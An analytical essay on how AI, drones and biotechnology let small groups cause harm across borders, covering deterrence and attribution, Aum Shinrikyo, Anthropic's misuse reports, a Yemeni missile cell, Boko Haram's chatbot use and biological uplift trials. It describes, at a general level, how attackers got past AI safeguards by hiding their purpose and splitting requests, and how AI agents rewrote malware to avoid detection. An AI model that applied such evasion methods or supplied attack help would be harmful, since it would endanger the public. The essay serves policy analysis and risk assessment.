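# Geopolitics when small groups and individuals can act at international scale

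## States, weapons and deterrence: the background

For most of modern history, only governments could do serious harm to a distant country. Killing thousands of its people, or frightening its rulers into changing policy, took soldiers, factories and the taxes to pay for both. The first atomic bombs were the extreme case. *Atom Bomb*, published in The Nation within two weeks of Hiroshima in 1945, put their cost at $2 billion, the price of nine days of world war. Several technologies, including genetic engineering, cheap drones and artificial intelligence, now reduce the skill, labour and money needed to do such harm. The question is what changes if ten people, or one, can carry out an attack that once needed a government.

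The effect of small actors (people or groups without the resources of a state) on geopolitics depends on what a state is and on how states keep one another from attacking. Statehood and deterrence both took shape when small actors could do only limited damage abroad.

### The state and its monopoly on force

The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state as "a human community that (successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use" of physical force inside a given territory (*Politics as a Vocation*, 1919). Weber defined the state by this means rather than by its purposes because, he argued, nearly every task has been taken on by some state, and none has always belonged to states alone.

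Under a monopoly on force in this sense, people other than soldiers and police may use violence, but only as far as the state permits. A householder who fights off a burglar, for example, is acting within limits set by law. Weber used "legitimate" to mean "considered to be legitimate", which describes what people believe and implies no moral approval. People may accept a ruler's right to command because of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in legal rules, so even a cruel government can count as legitimate. The reference to territory distinguishes a state from a church or a clan, whose authority follows its members wherever they live. The state's claim must also succeed in practice. Although a single murder does not refute it, the claim fails if a militia runs its own checkpoints year after year and the army cannot remove it.

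On this definition, a small actor can damage a state by fighting off the police or by persuading the population that the government cannot protect them, so that they stop believing in its right to command. *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, a spring 2026 essay in The New Atlantis on drones and AI, focuses mainly on the second danger, though whether the monopoly is weakening is disputed.

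European kings did not start out with such a monopoly. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) described a continuum of violent men that ran from bandits and pirates through tax collectors and regional lords to the king. Kings hired bandits in wartime, and the lords who brought troops to the royal army could also turn them against it. Tilly's explanation for how this ended was that "War makes states". A ruler who wanted to beat his rivals needed a larger and more permanent army, and to fund it he needed tax collectors, courts, accountants and lenders. The French crown borrowed 200,000 francs in 1522 to fight the emperor Charles V. By 1595 the national debt was 300 million francs, and by 1715 it was about 3 billion, or about eighteen years of royal revenue. Rulers then used the same apparatus to help disarm the nobles at home. The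 Tudors broke up the private bands of the English lords and razed their fortresses, and Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister of Louis XIII, began a similar campaign in France in the 1620s. Where ordinary people resisted taxes and recruitment hard enough, rulers gave them guarantees of rights and representative assemblies in exchange.

The economic historian Richard Bean attributed the rise of large, centralised states largely to weapons, arguing that better cannon in the fifteenth century made small forts indefensible. Tilly disagreed, because effective siege artillery arrived too late to have caused the change and engineers soon designed fortifications that could withstand it. But those fortifications were very expensive, so technology still gave an advantage to rulers with more tax revenue. Tilly called his argument tentative and drew it from Europe alone. He also compared governments with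 racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection against it. Even a reader who finds that comparison too cynical can accept that, as long as effective force is expensive, whoever can tax a large population will usually have more of it than anyone else.

### Costly weapons and cheap ones

Forty years before Tilly, the English writer George Orwell proposed as a general rule that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in Tribune in October 1945, he complained that newspapers had said little about the urgent question of how hard the bomb is to make. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. Workshops almost anywhere could make flintlock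 muskets, and Orwell thought the American and French revolutions depended on that. The breech-loading rifle was more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for their independence, sometimes with success. Since then, he thought, every advance in military technique had favoured the state over the individual, and the number of countries able to wage war on a grand scale had fallen from five in 1939 to three in 1945.

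Orwell expected the atomic bomb to concentrate power further. Only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort of making it, and he foresaw two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another, dividing the world between them in a "peace that is no peace". While the bomb was still a rumour, many people had believed that some "lonely lunatic in a laboratory" would soon be able to blow up civilisation. Orwell wrote that if the bomb had turned out as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have plunged the world back into barbarism or ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state, but he did not say which he thought more likely.

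Orwell argued that cheap, simple weapons favor ordinary people. He allowed for exceptions, but a bomb as easy to make as an alarm clock is probably a larger exception than he noticed. One musket achieves very little, and a rebellion with muskets needs thousands of people who agree enough to march together, so muskets give power to causes with wide support. A bomb that one person can build and set off without anyone's agreement gives power to whoever is most willing to use it, and that person may have no one else's support.

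The cost of manufacture is only one barrier to acquiring a weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) pointed out that Orwell, like everyone else in 1945, did not consider what happens when a super-state collapses. A weapon that only a superpower can afford to build may be much easier to steal or buy after that superpower collapses.

Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the fullest early case that technology would reverse the nuclear pattern. His Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that weapons of mass destruction had stayed in the hands of governments because nuclear weapons required practically unobtainable raw materials and closely guarded information, while biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices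 from individual molecules) and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", he wrote, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

He thought two further differences made the prospect worse. First, an engineered organism or a self-copying machine, unlike a bomb, can multiply, so the harm no longer depends on how much effort the attacker makes. Second, companies rather than military laboratories were developing the new technologies, and they were doing so for sale. Governments had kept bomb research inside places such as Los Alamos and watched for the radioactivity that tests released. They could hardly do the same with a commercial industry whose useful and dangerous products rest on the same science.

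Joy doubted that anyone could build defenses against these technologies in time, and feared that the defenses would be as dangerous as the threats. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, which meant deliberately limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The reasoning behind that decision was that such weapons take an enormous effort to create the first time, but hostile states or terrorists could then copy them easily. This bears on Orwell's rule, because even if only a government can develop a weapon at first, that difficulty may not keep it from others for long. Joy admitted that checking compliance with relinquishment would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

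Some of Joy's forecasts have not held up. He thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost any product molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but that date has passed without one. He was also too quick to claim that knowledge alone would be enough, because practical skill is harder to copy than written instructions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei quoted Joy at length and applied his warning to the AI models sold by Amodei's own company, Anthropic, and its competitors. Amodei reasoned that a person able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a career and a good deal to lose, while the people who most want to kill at random mostly lack the discipline to learn how. A model that could coach someone of average ability through the work, correcting mistakes over weeks or months, would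 supply the skill that Joy overlooked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general worry the vulnerable world hypothesis.

### Deterrence and attribution

States with nuclear weapons have relied on deterrence to avoid war with each other. To deter someone is to convince them that they would lose more than they could gain by an action. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, or to achieve so little that it is not worth attempting.

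A parked car illustrates both deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Patrick Swan explains denial with the example of an owner who locks the car, fits an alarm and leaves nothing valuable on the seat. A thief will probably look for an easier car. The law that sends car thieves to prison deters by punishment, but only if thieves expect the police to catch them. Tom Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, concluded that the threat of punishment often changes behaviour, and that its effect depends most on how certain people believe the punishment to be.

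In the nuclear case, missile submarines deter by punishment. They cannot stop an incoming strike, but an enemy who cannot find them has to expect retaliation. Deterrence by denial would require a shield good enough to make the strike pointless, which President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative aimed to build. Joy quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had followed the project closely, as saying that local defences might, at vast expense, let through only a few per cent of the missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was "nonsense". A few per cent of an arsenal of thousands of warheads is still enough to destroy many cities. The nuclear powers therefore came to depend mainly on punishment, which works only on an opponent that has something to lose and that the victim can identify.

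Attribution means establishing who carried out or sponsored an attack. A threat of punishment depends on it. Denial works without it, as a locked car resists any thief, whoever it is. Long-range missile attacks are easy to attribute, because satellites and radar can trace a launch to its source. Attacks by small actors are much harder to trace. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people with home-made bombs over 17 years while evading the FBI. He was identified after The New York Times and The Washington Post, under duress, published his manifesto and his brother recognised the ideas in it.

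Identifying the person at the scene may not establish who was responsible either. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in cargo trucks with false inventories and used them to strike bombers as far away as Siberia. The New Atlantis essay observes that a civilian driver can carry such a load without knowing it. Tracing the truck may therefore lead investigators only to the driver.

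### Who the actors are, and what counts as international scale

How far a government can rely on deterrence depends on what its opponent has to lose. Armed groups that hold territory are most like states. The Houthis govern part of Yemen and its population, so an enemy knows roughly where to aim, though American air strikes have not defeated them. A hidden cell, like the hijackers of 11 September 2001, has no land, and its members may already have decided to die. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo falls in between. It had a public following and a leader whom the police could arrest, yet it obtained the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds.

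Criminals usually want money, which gives them a reason to keep their victims alive and able to pay. But they may sell their skills to someone with other aims, and governments have readily bought such skills, as when the kings Tilly describes commissioned privateers to attack enemy shipping. Lone individuals are the hardest to detect in advance, since they have no accomplice who might talk and no messages to intercept. Kaczynski worked alone, and so, it seems, did Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher whom Amodei names as the probable organiser of the 2001 anthrax attacks.

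Companies are different because they have registered addresses, assets and managers whom a court can punish, and the largest are not small. They are relevant here because a private body can do the work of a state. Under a grant from the British Empire, the Hudson's Bay Company governed vast territories in North America for much of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, raising militias, enforcing laws and negotiating with indigenous peoples on its own account.

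Small groups and individuals can act at international scale in different ways. The most obvious is to kill a great many people. Contagious disease is the main fear here, because an epidemic crosses borders without further help from the person who started it. Amodei thinks a major biological attack could kill millions of people.

A group can also coerce a government while killing few people or none, for instance by shutting down water treatment plants or electricity substations and threatening to do it again. The New Atlantis essay argues that cheap drones with automatic targeting put such attacks within reach of small, loosely organised groups. Its leading examples are the Ukrainian operation and Israel's use, that same month, of drones launched from inside Iran to destroy radar and missile sites. Both show that inexpensive machines can hit well-defended targets far behind a border, but they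 are weaker support than they look because both had state backing, and the Israeli strike drew on vast amounts of intelligence. Coercion also requires a demand, which gives investigators something to work with, as Kaczynski's manifesto did.

The remaining route need not involve violence. A company that runs the satellites an army communicates through, or the data centres that hold a government's records, can affect the course of a war by withdrawing the service. The company has this power because the government has no substitute, and keeps it only until the government finds another supplier or takes control of the company.

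## What a small group needs to cause harm on a large scale

An attack that kills many people or shuts down part of a country requires six things. The attackers need knowledge of what to build or break, and the practical skill to do it, which reading alone does not give. They need labour, meaning enough hours of work from people they trust, and materials, from chemicals and electronics to a building to work in. They also need delivery, which means getting the weapon to its victims while it can still harm them, and concealment, which means keeping the police from discovering the plan until then.

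A group normally needs all six together. If it has an even chance of managing each one, its chance of managing all six is one in 64. A new tool that makes one of the six certain only doubles that, to one in 32, but a tool that raises every one of them from 50 to 80 per cent brings the total to about 26 per cent. Modest help with all six can therefore matter more than removing a single obstacle. Real attacks are less simple, since money can buy skill and a group that fails can try again. A group can also take what it lacks from others. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 got their materials and their delivery by seizing airliners. They killed nearly 3,000 people, and the official inquiry estimated that the plot cost no more than $500,000.

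AI, cheap drones and biotechnology each reduce some of the six requirements and leave others much as they were.

| | AI models | Cheap drones | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Find and explain published science | Come with most of it built in | Puts genetic data and methods in the open literature |
| Practical skill | Coach and correct, but cannot do the handwork | Take little training to fly | Simplifies some steps; the rest still take practice |
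| Labour | Do much of the programming, planning and paperwork | Let one operator do the work of several | Automates some laboratory work |
| Materials | Little direct effect | Make the aircraft cheap, but not the explosive | Makes genetic material cheap |
| Delivery | Can write guidance software | Carry a small load over walls and borders | Little help, unless the disease is contagious |
| Concealment | Leave records with the company, unless the model runs on the user's own computer | Keep the operator away from the target | Lets dangerous work resemble ordinary research |

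Drones have changed delivery more than any other technology. A small drone carries a few kilograms, so a group that wants a large effect has to send many or pick a target whose loss affects a whole region. Biotechnology has done the most to make materials easier to get. In 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues published their reconstruction of horsepox, a virus that no longer seems to circulate in nature, from pieces of DNA they had ordered by post. The result is good evidence that the materials have become easy to get, but not that the skill has, since Evans had worked on such viruses for decades.

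### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, probably came closer than any other small actor to running a private weapons of mass destruction programme. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and colleagues, examines how the cult pursued these weapons, drawing on interviews with senior members in prison.

Few terrorist groups have had as many resources as Aum. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan, more than a thousand of whom had given up their jobs and families to live and work in its compounds. Estimates of its wealth range from a few hundred million dollars to about a billion. Its scientists had real training, but they were few and young. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the chemical work, had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had been a graduate student working on viruses.

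The biological programme failed. From 1990 the cult sprayed parts of Tokyo with what it believed to be botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it tried to spread anthrax from the roof of one of its own buildings. Neighbours complained of the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The anthrax was a strain that vets use in vaccines, and the cult may never have had a working toxin. Endo had read the literature, but he lacked the practical experience to judge that his product was ineffective.

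The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Tsuchiya made sarin in a laboratory in 1993, and the leaders ordered a factory to produce some 70 tonnes of it. The factory leaked, made its workers ill and never ran properly. In June 1994 the cult used the smaller quantities it had to attack a neighbourhood in the city of Matsumoto, aiming at judges who were hearing a case against it. The attack killed eight people.

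On 1 January 1995 a Japanese newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the cult's main compound. The leaders destroyed most of their stock. In March, expecting a police raid, they hurriedly ordered a new batch, which was impure. Five men carried it onto five trains in plastic bags and pierced the bags with umbrella tips, and the liquid evaporated slowly from the floor. Thousands of people went to hospital and 14 died, but members of the cult had planned to kill on the scale of cities.

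Aum had more than enough money, labour and materials, but it fell short on practical skill and delivery, and both got worse when it could no longer work in secret. The Japanese police had been reluctant for years to investigate a religious body, and the subway attack might well have been far deadlier if they had waited a few more months. Danzig and colleagues compared living alongside such a group to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty but some are loaded.

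With competent advice from a present-day AI model, Endo could have learned that his work was failing. Such advice would have helped less with a leaking factory and untrained workers, and it could only have helped leaders who were willing to listen. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's strict hierarchy, which got the programmes started and paid for, also distorted its members' judgement of how well the programmes were going.

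### Computer intrusion, from state services to one person

Breaking into computers requires little besides knowledge, skill and labour, since the internet handles delivery and the only materials are a laptop and an account. If AI helps small actors anywhere, it should help them here. The most detailed evidence so far is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The company's investigators look for accounts that break its rules, study what the users asked its model Claude to do, link related accounts and ban them. They chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that these are not typical, so the cases don't show how common such misuse is. They also tried to judge uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with a tool than without it, from the speed,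 scale and depth of each operation, but they had no comparison group.

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that ran intrusions largely through AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Less than a year later, the company found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. Agent software that anyone can download had helped the method spread.

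Anthropic connects one Russian-speaking operator with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. AI agents checked whether security products detected the operator's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Defenders used to be able to slow attackers down by learning to detect their tools, because replacing a tool took work, but it now takes far less.

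Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates in Hunan, targeted about fifty organisations and kept AI agents searching for software flaws around the clock. In one month, one of their automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws unknown to the manufacturers. It is unclear who the operators were working for. Anthropic classes the operation as espionage, and the material it collected matched the interests of the Chinese state, but the intrusions its members carried out by hand were all against victims inside China.

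Some of the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. Another went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A separate Russian-speaking criminal attacked some thirty AI companies in about four days but failed to reach the target, an unreleased version of Claude.

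The smallest actor was one French-speaking activist, who ran a campaign that would once have needed a team. In the spring of 2026 this person targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included about 140,000 records that listed people's political opinions. The activist then built an anonymously hosted search service where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the passwords that software uses to access an AI model, so the usage was billed to the keys' owners.

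These are serious harms, but nobody died and no power station shut down. The closest case to physical damage came when the ShinyHunters affiliates broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. Anthropic also found no new techniques. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit, and in several of the worst break-ins a person directed every step. The attackers mainly gained cheap labour, along with enough skill to navigate systems they did not understand.

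Anthropic's investigators concluded that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, investigators had long attributed polished work to states and crude work to amateurs. This change makes it harder to identify those responsible, and therefore to threaten them with punishment.

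Cheap labour helped propagandists less, because even with writing nearly free, they still had to find an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anyone read them. Of the nine influence campaigns that Anthropic described, the ones with the widest real audience had state broadcasters to carry their material. Fraud was easier, because a swindler can win over victims one at a time. A Chinese company that ran dating apps used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk with at least 25,000 people within two weeks.

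### The missile engineers in northern Yemen

Six of Anthropic's cases concerned conventional weapons, three of them in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni case is the most relevant to small groups. A cell in the north of the country was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The cell used Claude to develop the guidance software, a job for which a state would have used a team of software engineers. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. They hid the purpose of the software and spread their requests over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through.

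The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours its members were back asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. But by the time the company banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation software that runs without Claude, so it could still use that software after losing Claude's engineering help.

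Anthropic did not name the cell, but the Houthis control northern Yemen. El Deeb (2026), in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, reported for the Associated Press that Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthi political bureau, called it "unreasonable and illogical" to suppose that the Houthis would depend on open sources. Al-Assad said that their forces had built up their own modern production during the war with Saudi Arabia. He has good reason to say so, and his statement does not rule out that engineers in Houthi territory used Claude. But it does point to a limit on what the case can prove. Anthropic observed that the users in all the weapons-design cases already had the hardware and the expertise to go with it. Claude helped with one missing part of a programme that already had rockets and a place to test them. A small group without rockets would have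 had nothing to install the software in.

In a Russian case, Anthropic judged that a small team of freelancers with ties to a regional university, rather than a state body, was designing a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team got as far as running simulations and loading code onto real circuit boards. Its members claimed that the Russian defence ministry funded them, but Anthropic could not confirm this.

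All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sees only its own customers. It can read a request for guidance code but cannot observe a launch, and it loses track of users who move to a competitor or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Outsiders cannot check most of the logs. Press accounts of the cases repeat Anthropic's findings without independently confirming them, although Microsoft had separately described the Russian operator's method of attacking hotel guests in July. Anthropic also has commercial interests. It accused seven Chinese laboratories of copying Claude's abilities by collecting its answers on a huge scale, and warned that the copies lack Claude's safeguards. That may well be true, but those laboratories are also its competitors. However, a company gains little from announcing that its product helped design missiles,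 and the admission that safeguards failed is more credible because it is embarrassing.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Evidence from the users themselves comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram and its offshoot, Islamic State West Africa Province. She published the study in July 2026 and returned to it in December. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people. According to ADF Magazine, they had been mid-level commanders and technical specialists and were last active in 2024.

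They told Juelich that both factions used chatbots to plan attacks, get help with weapons, avoid detection and review missions afterwards. The groups had set up specialised units for this and trained their own members. Fighters asked the chatbots how to use weapons they had just captured. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one man who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* describes another man's recollection that his group had learned from AI-assisted analysis to send smaller, better coordinated units into battle instead of large crowds of fighters.

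That remark is about practical skill. Aum's members learned by accident and injury, and a patient adviser can spare a group some of that. But Boko Haram used the advice to improve the way it already fought. The Decoder's *terrorist groups are using every major ai chatbot for attack planning* quotes the judgement that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", and a warning that terrorists may come to seek the same help with chemical and biological weapons. Acts Social's *Digital Shadows* reports that Islamic State West Africa Province's first direct attack with drones, on a military base in Borno, used four drones carrying grenades. Foreign trainers and outside support also helped the group develop its skills, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

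The interviews rest on memory, and nobody can check them against the groups' actual chats. They also can't show how many more people died because of the advice. Boko Haram is an insurgency with bases, fighters and captured arms, so its case shows what AI adds to an organisation that already has labour and materials. But the interviews and Anthropic's evidence have different gaps. Anthropic could read the requests but not see what came of them, while Juelich's informants had been there for the fighting. This makes it hard to dismiss both sources, and both describe groups using AI to replace scarce specialists. Juelich's informants were also describing the much weaker models of 2023 and 2024.

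*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes a test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The office reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. The plans supplied knowledge, but the investigators did not have to find explosives, train anyone or keep a plot from the police.

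### Trials of biological uplift

The gap between knowing how to make a weapon and being able to make one matters most in biology, because a contagious disease would spread without a delivery system. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that require similar skills and compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

OpenAI published an early trial of this kind in January 2024, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. With access to GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy and the students' 0.25 points higher, differences small enough to be chance. Later models made a larger difference. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on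 average, against 25 per cent for those with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on several sets of problems.

The results look different when people have to do the laboratory work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a study in which the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the novices with AI models, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) of those with only the internet.

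With so few successes in either group, the trial could have detected only an enormous effect on completion. The results for individual tasks are somewhat more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, a basic laboratory skill, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI being either a useful tutor or a useless one. The trial is, however, evidence against the idea that a chatbot of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists within weeks.

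These trials tested models from 2025 or earlier, and their results go out of date quickly. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models had fallen well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance for its current models.

The five biological cases in the same publication involved working scientists rather than beginners. Most had links to state-supported or military research, and all had got around Anthropic's ban on users in their countries. One wanted help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily, and another was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic did not allege that any of them meant harm, since the same work can lead to vaccines. In the bird flu case, safeguards had restricted the researcher to weak models, which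 helped mostly with clerical work. A review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The biological misuse that Anthropic has documented therefore concerns people who already had laboratories and training. None of it involves the disturbed loner whom Amodei fears, though such a person might be using a model that no company monitors.

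### Disagreement about the attacks to expect

In October 2026 Juelich, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and others wrote the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out what caused it. The paper examines mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, sketches two hypothetical cases, and makes nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen. The group worded the predictions so that events could prove them false, which is rarer in this field than it should be and will make it harder to claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Even if the predictions prove correct, they would not show how likely the attack had been.

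In July, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, had published a less alarmed assessment, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. In it, Byman and Subrahmanian (2026) argued that AI "will not transform terrorism overnight". They expected it to make propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning easier, while also giving counterterrorism agencies better tools. In December, Daniel Byman wrote in his editor's introduction to Juelich's article that terrorist groups were turning to AI for far more than propaganda. This is consistent with the earlier paper, which had mentioned planning, but the emphasis has changed.

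The CSIS and Belfer positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Byman and Subrahmanian were judging AI's overall effect on terrorism, and most terrorism could keep changing slowly until the day of an exceptional attack. Aum likewise had no effect on most terrorism in 1994.

Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorists and other dangerous organisations, argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that AI will matter to terrorists chiefly by letting them hit chosen targets accurately from a distance. He thinks the discussion has focused on the wrong scale. Terrorists have usually made up for poor weapons with ambushes and recruits willing to die. A drone that recognises its target would give them another option. Armies hesitate to use such weapons because they may hit the wrong target, wasting an expensive munition or causing an outcry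 by killing the wrong people. A group willing to hit anyone who roughly fits a description has far less reason to hesitate, and open-weight models that run on simple devices are already good enough for that purpose. Fishman expects such attacks within the next few years, probably by drone.

Fishman also doubts that biological terrorism must mean a plague. A group would have to make, store and spread a weapon, and it might prefer to disrupt farming, at less risk to itself. He compares this with the AK-47, which changed politics across the world even though an attacker with a rifle could kill far fewer people than one with a bomb. He does not claim that small attacks are the gravest danger from AI, and he thinks AI labs are right to guard against catastrophic ones. He discloses that his company, Cinder, sells safety services to AI firms.

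Fishman makes the stronger case about likelihood. A precise attack on one person or one building takes few materials and little labour, and cheap drones and free software already provide much of what else it requires. A man-made epidemic still depends on laboratory skill that nearly all of Active Site's volunteers lacked. But which danger matters more also depends on how many people it could kill. Terrorists have killed between several thousand and several tens of thousands of people a year in recent decades, so an epidemic that killed a million would equal decades of ordinary terrorism. Even a very small chance of such an epidemic would therefore matter a great deal, provided that someone able to start one would also want to.

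## How likely it is that someone would use such power

Most of the people who could start an epidemic have never shown any wish to. Amodei argues that killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, and that few people have had both until now because those with the training usually have too much to lose. He thinks AI will give the ability to people who have the motive but not the training. If he is right, more people will have both, and an attack will become more likely.

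The first premise is nearly true by definition, although it leaves out accidents. Amodei admits that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which counts against the second. He replies that people who succeed at a difficult attack will be capable, even if ability and motive rarely go together in the general population. This reply works well for plots that needed skill, but less well for shootings and simple bombings. He predicts that once mass killing no longer requires skill, less able people will attempt it, as they already do in school shootings.

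The third premise depends on how much help AI gives in practice. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. In the laboratory trial from that summer, novices with AI did only slightly better than those without it, which gives the premise less support. Both findings concern models that are now old.

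Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that a model may be able to help with an attack that hardly anyone wants to carry out. A disease may well infect the attacker, it cannot pick out particular victims, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work would also take months, and most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for it. Amodei considers this flimsy protection, because motives change and committed terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have shown plenty of patience. He also argues that someone who wants to kill as many people as possible will probably appear sooner or later, and that biology is the obvious means. He would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

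People who work in biosecurity laboratories tend to give the objection more weight. Abi Olvera interviewed several of them for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, published by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, and concluded that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a virus, and vaccinating their own side first would reveal the plan. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable, and AI makes those easier to use too. This argument is persuasive about groups with goals such as territory or a change of policy. It is much less persuasive about a person who wants to kill without limit, because an uncontrollable weapon has no obvious drawback for them.

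### A simple model

Even when the motive is rare, an attack becomes more likely as more people become capable of it. Let N be the capable population, the number of people or groups able to carry out a given kind of attack, and let p be the chance that any one of them attacks in a given year. The expected number of attacks is then Np a year. Each actor holds back for a year with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, the chance that all N hold back for T years is (1 − p)^(NT), so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

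Suppose, for illustration, that each capable person has a 1 in 10 million chance of carrying out an attack in any given year. With 30,000 capable people, an attack would happen about once every 330 years on average, and the chance of at least one within 50 years would be about 14 per cent. With 30 million capable people, there would be an average of three attacks a year, and only about one year in 20 would pass without one. The increase comes entirely from the larger number of capable people, because each person's chance of attacking is the same in both cases.

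The model holds p fixed while N grows a thousandfold, but p probably wouldn't stay fixed. It could well fall, because someone who struggles for years to get a weapon probably wants to use it, as the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo did, whereas most people who gain the same power from a general-purpose AI model will never have looked for it. If p fell to a tenth of its old value, the larger population would produce about one attack every three years instead of three a year. To keep the risk at one attack in 330 years, p would have to fall a thousandfold, to 1 in 10 billion. Amodei's second premise implies that p would rise instead, because the newcomers would be more dangerous than the trained scientists. If they were ten times as dangerous, there would be 30 attacks a year.

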